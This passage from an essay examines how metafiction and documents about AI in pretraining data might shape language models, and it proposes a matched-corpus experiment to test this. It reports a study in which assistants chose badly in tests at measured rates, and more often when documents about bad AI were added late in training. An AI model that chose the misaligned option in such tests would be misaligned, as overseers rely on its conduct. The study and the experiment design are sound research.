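After all four models had the same assistant tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose badly only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. When Tice and colleagues instead added the bad examples late in training, the finished assistant behaved worse, which is the result Marks and colleagues cite. The timing of the documents in training evidently matters, as well as their number.

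Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction. One version used 5,219 out-of-copyright stories, rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a steadfast artificial companion for Huckleberry Finn. Another used 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a made-up marker. Both worked much worse than the direct documents. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery. They also point out that the direct documents closely resembled the test, so the comparison doesn't show that fiction as such has little influence.

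Adding 1% of extra text about a kind of character can greatly change what a model predicts that character will do. This is the most useful lesson for metafiction, but a novel like *Mist* is more likely to affect how a model writes invented characters than how a chatbot describes itself, because the novel isn't about AI.

Models also only had to choose between two options in the test, which they could do correctly from descriptions alone. Stories could well matter more when a model has to write a character's lines.

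The quantities also differ greatly. Creative writing made up 1.9% of the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted. If 0.5% of that were metafiction (the invented figure from the earlier examples), metafiction would be about 0.01% of the corpus, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues added. Removing so little might have no detectable effect on a model.

### A test with matched corpora

None of these studies varied the amount of metafiction. A study that did could train models on four versions of one corpus:

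| | Writing about metafiction kept | Writing about metafiction removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Metafictional stories kept** | The full corpus | *Mist*, but no essays on it |
| **Metafictional stories removed** | Essays on *Mist*, but no *Mist* | Neither |

Researchers would have to replace whatever they removed with similar text. If they took out *Vanity Fair*, they would put in another Victorian novel of about the same length whose narrator doesn't address the reader. Otherwise, the models would also differ in how much fiction they had trained on. Fan writers' notes should stay the same in all four versions, because differences in them would make the result hard to interpret.

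A classifier will miss some of the stories. If it catches 60% of them (another invented figure), the other 40% stay in the versions that are supposed to have none. A fifth version should therefore have extra metafiction, perhaps 1% of the total. For a small model trained on 10 billion tokens, that is 100 million tokens, or about a thousand novels. Stories by people would be better than synthetic ones, which would also teach the habits of the model that wrote them.

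Small models are also easier to train repeatedly. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, so they could do only one run for each version. With smaller models, researchers could train several on each corpus from different random starting points, then check whether models trained on different corpora differ more than models trained on the same one.

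The simplest test would use Roland and So's measure, the gain in bits per word, on newly written stories that no model could have memorised. The stories should come in pairs by the same writer, one metafictional and one not. If the metafiction in the corpus improved prediction by 0.10 bits per word on the metafictional stories and 0.08 on the others (invented figures), only the difference of 0.02 would be specific to metafiction.

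The models would also write stories from neutral openings, and readers who didn't know which model wrote each story would count the fourth-wall breaks. If one model broke the fourth wall in 1% of its stories and another in 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 stories from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also record who breaks the fourth wall and, separately, what follows, because a corpus could change how often the break is a joke without changing how often a character despairs.

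Comparing pairs of openings would show whether a model has learned which cues suggest a fourth-wall break, as well as how often breaks occur overall. In one opening, the woman at Hobday's table has a notebook, and in the other she has come about the cat. If extra metafiction in training only raises the base rate, it should multiply the odds of a break by the same factor after both openings. A larger factor after the notebook opening would mean that the model has also learned to treat the notebook as a cue.

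Finally, the researchers could tune all the models as assistants in the same way, ask them Templeton and colleagues' four questions, and look for the fourth-wall feature. They should train the autoencoders on the same text for every model, including some metafiction, or the feature would have little chance to appear. If the feature were just as active in models that had trained on almost no metafiction or writing about it, its link with questions about the self would probably come from somewhere else, such as the assistant tuning or stories about robots.
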